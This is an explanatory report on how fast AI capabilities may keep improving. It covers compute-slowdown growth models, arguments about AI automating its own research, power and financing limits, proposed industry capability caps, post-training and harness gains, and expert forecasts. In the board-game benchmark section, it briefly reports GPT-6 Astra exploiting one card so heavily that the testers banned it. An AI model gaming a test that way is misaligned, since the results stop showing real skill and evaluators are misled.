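Predicting what happens when companies can no longer buy computers at the present rate takes more than extending a trend line. Economists approach such questions with growth models, which are equations relating the speed of improvement to its inputs. Two growth models of AI make nearly opposite predictions. In one, progress slows in step with compute, while in the other, AI takes over AI research and progress could speed up even if nobody installed another chip.

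### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two facts about the years up to 2025. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew at a steady exponential rate. Their first equation links the two:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, F can be almost any smooth function, C is the compute used to train the model, and A measures how good the training methods are. If a new method gives the same model with half the compute, A has doubled. A company can therefore double A × C, its "effective compute", either by using twice the compute or by finding methods twice as good.

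The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, E is the compute used for experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods get better, the bottom of that fraction rises, so percentage growth falls unless E rises too. Growth settles at a steady rate when the top and bottom rise equally fast:

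growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The last step puts the two equations together. If companies expand training and experiments in proportion, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must have been constant, because horizons and compute both grew steadily. Everything in front of "growth of compute" is then a fixed number, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

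The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. If compute quadruples in a year, methods become about 3.7 times as good, effective compute rises about 15-fold, and the horizon becomes 15^0.45, or about 3.4, times as long. A seven-month doubling time means growth of 3.3 times a year, which is close to 3.4, so the estimates fit the period they came from.

### A test on two families of models

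If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for families built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight families that each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

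A single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, meaning that compute accounted for about 91% of the variation left after the researchers allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The points levelled off a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. When the researchers counted only the compute that a well-proportioned training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949.

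That is a good fit across a roughly ten-thousand-fold range of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. It also doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show whether new methods come mainly from compute or from people.

### One-month tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because models have more progress left to make when the slowdown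 begins.

The slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data could make the delays much longer. When the researchers let γ fall as compute rises, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

These dates look too late, because they start from a seven-month doubling time and METR's November estimate was 3.6 months. The proportional rule can still be used to calculate the effect of slower compute growth. Suppose the best model has a 40-hour horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, its horizon would be about 400 hours a year later. If the growth of compute halves, so that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months. The horizon after a year is then about 127 hours, which is still triple where it started. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, takes 15 months to reach instead of seven and a half,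 which is a serious delay for a company whose plans depend on month-long tasks.

When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equations and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In practice, hiring would probably slow too, since the same investors pay for both staff and compute.

### Does compute still set the pace?

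The proportional rule fits the past two years badly. By early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that companies had not increased their compute any faster than before. Under the rule and the estimates above, that growth would require compute to grow more than thirteenfold a year.

The rule could still hold if compute did jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute may explain some of the results from early 2026. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR investigated Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration there, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. The growth model also includes experimental compute, so METR's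 finding weakens the model but doesn't refute it.

A better defence is that companies found a large one-time gain. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, used to take up a tiny share of the compute. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gives the stage fifty times as much compute without buying more chips. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute, and the old relationship might return.

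The more serious weakness is that Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research but labour, human or artificial, does not. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins. Their result is therefore not evidence that AI won't speed up its own development.

### Research that feeds on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes instead that AI systems can do every task in AI research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that only the software improves.

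Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

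If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Forethought argues that software might improve enormously first. The dividing line between the two cases is where the work required also doubles each time, exactly cancelling the doubling of the workforce.

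Forethought sums this up with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Progress can still be fast for a while as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year.

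Historical estimates of r vary widely. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these studies miss, Forethought put r for current AI at roughly 1 to 4. But the researchers in those studies had more compute almost every year, and some of their discoveries may have depended on it. For fixed hardware, Forethought lowered its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, so both outcomes remain possible.

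### Three bottlenecks

Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Forethought replies that better methods reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can often replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their two versions of the analysis gave conflicting results, so the historical data have not settled the question.

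Progress also can't accelerate beyond a certain point if each generation of AI needs months of training before it can work on the next. Forethought responds that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought expects this bottleneck to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but admits that the question is open.

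AI agents may also run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A later METR experiment, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, is consistent with this. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. That result applies to the agents METR tested, and a better agent may find improvements that they could not.

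### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the argument into a condition that companies could measure. AI progress accelerates without any growth in people or compute if

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI gain from better methods) > 1

The return to research is the growth of methods divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They use 6.5 for the last term because models trained with 2.7 times as much compute have scored about 6.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point would have to make AI research more than about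 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high.

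The feedback therefore looks too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. AI help still adds to progress now, on top of the people and chips that companies keep adding. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Whitfill is also the first author of the compute-slowdown model, so he evidently doesn't consider its central assumption settled.

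Faster research might still do little for many users. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to most of the economy. AI could become extremely good at the narrow ones and use them in its own development, while its ability to handle a difficult client or plan a school year improved no faster than before.

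### Chips, power, data and money

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would grow almost 400-fold in five years.

The electricity supply won't grow nearly that fast. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI can take a larger share of that electricity, and newer chips do more calculation per unit. But to keep capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, those two changes would together have to multiply it by nearly 200, which seems implausible. If the agency is roughly right, compute growth will probably slow before 2030.

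The agency said new data centres are also constrained by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grid can currently support. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

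Data is harder to measure because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most apparent progress in methods is progress in data. If so, a shortage of good data would slow both halves of effective compute's contribution, since new methods would also help less. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect depends on the kind of data. A company can gain only once from filtering bad text out of its training collection, but it can keep making new problems and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and AI can help make them.

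Money could run short much more suddenly than electricity. AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If investors lost confidence, companies could cancel orders for new chips within months.

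A crash would sharply slow the growth of compute and might stop it for some years, but it wouldn't return the industry to the compute it had in 2020. The chips that companies had already installed would remain, and their new owners would have strong reasons to keep using them.

### Limits by agreement

AI companies could also decide to stop. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes such a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His metric is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of training. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, kept out of the training data.

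The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's results as losses. A loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the first loss is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely text fragments, and the second to choosing among about 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone.

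Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published their own essay on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. The company still had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by mid-November, so a pause by one developer need not delay its products for long.

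Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company would measure its models on its own private code, so the same score could mean different things at OpenAI and at Anthropic. He also warned that a cap on this stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, so a cap at that loss would have allowed the whole improvement.

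Kaplan's example is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only measure, but not against limits in general. Companies could agree on a broader test, and Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays. Without one, each company would have to trust its rivals' reports about models that only those rivals can examine.

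An agreement with several steps would mostly change the timing of progress. If each company eventually met the safeguards, capability would rise in stages. Companies below the limit could keep improving until they reached it, and many users might therefore see better models throughout a pause at the frontier.

### From slower to stopped

In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, progress continues even if the amount of compute is fixed. Their proportional rule gives zero growth in that case because it describes only the exponential rate that growth settles into. Under the second equation, methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, A rises by the same amount every year, so methods that double in the first year of the freeze are five times as good after four years as at the start. With a γ of 0.45, a 40-hour horizon then becomes about 55 hours after one year, 66 after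 two, 75 after three and 83 after four.

Improvement would stop if better methods were useless without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or the quality of methods, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, improving methods from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 50 adds nothing. Past advances in methods have helped large training runs much more than small ones, which gives some support to a milder version of this. But researchers may have found those methods because they expected ever more compute. With a fixed amount, they would have good reason to look for methods that suited it.

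Compute would also have to stop growing everywhere, and flat spending would not stop it. A company that buys the same number of chips every year still has more chips each year until the old ones wear out. It can also move compute from experiments to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Without any new chips, a company with that split could make its next run five times larger by cutting its experiments nearly in half.

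An agreement could stop progress even without a shortage of inputs, but it would have to cover reinforcement learning and new methods as well as the first stage of training. It would also have to include every company able to build a frontier model, because any company left out could keep raising the highest level of capability. And it would have to be permanent, or set conditions for resuming work that nobody ever met.

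The remaining possibility is a hard ceiling on what AI can do. Forethought accepts that some ceiling must exist for any fixed amount of hardware, but sees no reason to expect it to be only slightly above human ability. At a ceiling, unlike in a shortage, a company could multiply its compute, search for new methods with AI's help and still get nothing better. GPT-4.5 looked a little like evidence of a ceiling in early 2025, but OpenAI had already released o1, which was much better than GPT-4 because of a different kind of training.

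## Experiments on improvement without larger training runs

OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 without improving the first stage of training. Even if nobody ever trained a larger model, companies could still train existing ones further, let them work longer on each problem, run them with better software, or use their best models to train smaller ones. It is unclear how much these methods could improve models.

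*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects early results of this kind and converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would. For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, and it then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools cost about 0.1% as much as its original training.

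Most of the techniques in the survey improved a model more than using five times as much training compute would have, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains could also be very narrow. Training a model on human demonstrations and preferences improved its ability to follow instructions more than using 3,900 times the compute would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. The survey didn't determine how large the gains would be if the techniques were combined.

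### Further training

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI gave Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, further reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks from Surge's collections. An attempt that met 3 of a task's 12 requirements earned a reward of 0.25, but one that met all 12 and broke something that used to work earned nothing. The researchers left Kimi's original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, using 64 Nvidia H200 chips.

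The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. It rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on the much smaller Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where some tasks would take an expert hundreds of hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Each new score comes from a single run, so the results on the smaller tests are noisy. But the improvement also appeared on tests released after Surge had collected its tasks, so it is unlikely that the model had just learned the benchmarks.

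Most of Kimi's failures before training were near-misses. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing software, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues think the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned in training to finish the work by covering every requirement and checking the result properly.

Experiments with small chess models fit this explanation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first try. It helped less when models had 16 tries, and more of the original training often helped more. So further training partly works by making a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which is still valuable to anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking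 every step.

The Chinese company Xiaomi reports the costs and results of two reinforcement learning runs in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A $2.6 million run raised its larger model's score on DeepSWE from 58.4% to 72.6%. A $0.9 million run raised the score of its smaller model, which has less than a third of the parameters, from 48.7% to 65.7%, above the larger model's starting score.

A company can't repeat this indefinitely with the same model and the same problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the gains follow a curve that levels off:

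share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, using twice M gives two thirds of the possible gain, four times M gives four fifths, and ten times M gives about 91%. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it correctly predicted the second half, up to 100,000 hours of chip time.

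However, using more precise arithmetic in the last step of the model's calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A company that gave up on larger models would therefore miss out on real gains, even if it was very good at further training.

### More compute at the time of use

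A model can also do better with the same weights if it has time to write out more reasoning, test its work and try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual and allowed up to 999 answers in each attempt. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
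|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, whereas someone asking a real question often can't tell which of several answers to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the software gave them feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

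On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The models nearly always began repeating the same answer before using up their tokens, and the software then stopped them. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most when a model can search, use tools and check itself. A model can check whether a mathematical program gives the right number, but in a medical conversation it gets no signal that its advice was poor. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was probably small because testers already use very large budgets there.

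Newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. Some of the benefit of longer work therefore comes from better training. If companies stopped training models altogether, users could still buy more compute per task, but the models would get no better at using it.

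### Better agent software

An AI agent consists of a model and a program around it, often called a harness or scaffold, that controls what text the model receives, runs the tools it calls, and returns the results. A bad harness can make a strong model perform poorly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved, and the test cost $40,705. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations.

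The score rose 45 points at less than half the cost, mostly because the earlier setup lacked memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models. Customers who already use those features won't get the same gain.

Other comparisons found effects ranging from large to almost none. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested models in nearly 6,000 attempts at questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best of three harnesses beat the worst by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One harness also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap, rather than how it organised the work.

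The results did not support Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their harness. Older programming tests do show something like the predicted pattern. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the SWE-bench programming test ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, perhaps because those models left fewer failures for a harness to fix.

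A new harness may make the work cheaper even when it doesn't raise the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks and found that the harness barely affected accuracy for two of them. But one of those two, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A company should still test a new harness on its own work before switching, because some jobs that used to work may start to fail. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves without raising the total.

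Programs can also do some of this engineering. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which automated revisions to the harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

### Distillation into smaller models

In distillation, a large model writes out solutions and a smaller model trains on them. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that learning from a larger model's detailed explanations improved a model about as much as using ten times the training compute, for about 2.5% of the original training cost. Their estimate doesn't show how close small models can now get to the best large ones.

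Xiaomi used distillation to make a 9-billion-parameter version of its MiMo model, less than 1% of the size of its largest. It then trained the small model further with reinforcement learning and reports improvements across several kinds of task. Techniques that work on a frontier model can therefore also help one that runs on much cheaper hardware.

Distillation mainly gives smaller models abilities that a larger model already has, so it does little to improve the best models. It matters much more for forecasting who will have access, because it is one way for the models on laptops and free accounts to keep catching up after the best models stop improving. This works only if the developers of the large models allow it or fail to prevent it.

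### Do better methods need bigger computers?

A company with a fixed budget could also look for better ways to train a model from scratch. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that new methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that improvement came from. They took a small modern model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same standard. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

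Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help more on bigger computers. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a low standard, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. If that trend continued up to the computers of 2023, even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

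If the extrapolation is roughly right, people with small computers gained far less than the headline figure from those years of research. Gundlach and colleagues think the improvement at the smallest scales could be as little as 20-fold.

A frontier company whose compute stopped growing would keep the transformer's full advantage over LSTMs, but that advantage would no longer grow each year. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers with one further improvement. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The yearly gain comes from building larger models, so it would end if the models stayed the same size.

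The company would then need new inventions. One as good as the transformer would still help enormously at today's scale, but such inventions are rare, and a small test might not show how valuable they are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods work best at large scale only because compute kept growing. If so, the search might go better.

### Learning from practice

People have to build better training and better software, but a model that learned from experience could improve while people used it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests for this kind of learning. Models repeatedly played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They had the rulebook, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count.

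In July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and remained far below an experienced human, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Poor tactics were part of the problem. Players take "fatigue" for mistakes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks of cards instead of trying different ones. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

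By the autumn, this result was partly out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-6 Astra learned to exploit one card so effectively that Epoch banned the card, and that frontier models now play better on average than the median human. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch compares a model's performance in a run of ten games with its performance in a run of two. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with the longer run, and other recent models achieved two or three more.

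Some models can now learn from practice without any change to their weights, but further practice soon adds little. Epoch AI stopped testing runs of 18 games because the extra games made little difference. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, argued that the benchmark's arrangements for notes and memory held models back, and Epoch accepts that the test probably doesn't show the best the models could do.

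### How much improvement is left in existing models?

Without a larger training run, today's models could probably become noticeably better at programming and similar work that a computer can check. One round of further training has added roughly 5 to 20 percentage points to scores on difficult programming benchmarks, for a few million dollars or less. Companies can't simply add the gains from letting a model work longer and improving the software around it, because several techniques may fix the same failure. For example, better software or better training might each stop a model from losing track of its notes, but a company that did both would get that improvement only once.

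None of these experiments ran long enough to show how many years the gains would last, but Khatri and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea. If B is 1 and a company has already achieved half the possible gain, ten times as much reinforcement learning takes it to about 91%, and another tenfold increase takes it to 99%. Tenfold increases can happen quickly. OpenAI increased this kind of compute by more than that between o1 and o3. Existing methods and problems might therefore support a year or two of clear progress on a given model. After that, further gains would depend on new training problems and better methods, and would be harder to predict.

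The case is weaker for work that is hard to check, such as medical advice. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of its larger model's reinforcement learning budget on AI graders that compare the quality of solutions, and reports gains in web development, which tests can't fully check. But web development is still close to programming. On HealthBench, even an enormous token budget barely helped, so there is less reason to expect better medical advice from the same models.

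## Expert forecasts and their record

A growth model uses only the inputs it is given. Experts can also consider things that are hard to measure, such as how long investors will stay patient, but their forecasts rarely show how they weighed each factor. Most surveys ask when AI will reach some very high level of ability, so the answers are better evidence of the pace of progress than of whether next year's models will be better.

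### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly since the summer of 2025. For *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The institute also questioned 58 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and 1,022 members of the public.

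In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

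In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result.

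The panel's short-term forecasts are more useful to someone planning for next year. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Even the public expected task length to double within about eight months. Experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

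Survey answers about distant dates depend heavily on wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

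The options a survey offers also affect what it can show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert thought 23% would choose rapid. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording. Nobody could choose "no progress", so the question can't show how many experts expected it.

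### Doubting the route to general intelligence

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. About three quarters of the 475 people who answered its survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to a very distant goal, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect better models every year, either because larger models would improve without becoming general or because researchers would find other methods. The result is sometimes wrongly cited as evidence that most researchers expected AI to stop improving.

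Prominent forecasters in late 2026 also disagree about how fast and how far AI will improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised an earlier forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

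Ege Erdil, a researcher, expects a longer wait. In the 27 November debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. So Erdil doesn't rule out something close to Patel's forecast, but considers it much less likely.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier, including the one for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as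 in the scenario. At that speed, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

None of these three predicts that models will stop improving. Even full automation in 2040 would require AI far better than today's. But someone deciding whether to train for a ten-year career in accounting would plan very differently based on Patel's dates than on Erdil's.

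### The OECD's four scenarios

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has considered the possibility that AI progress might stall. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios based on information available up to October 2025. The table shows how long a task the best AI could complete with 50% success in mid-2030 under three of these scenarios.

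| Scenario | Software engineering | Using websites |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 14 days |

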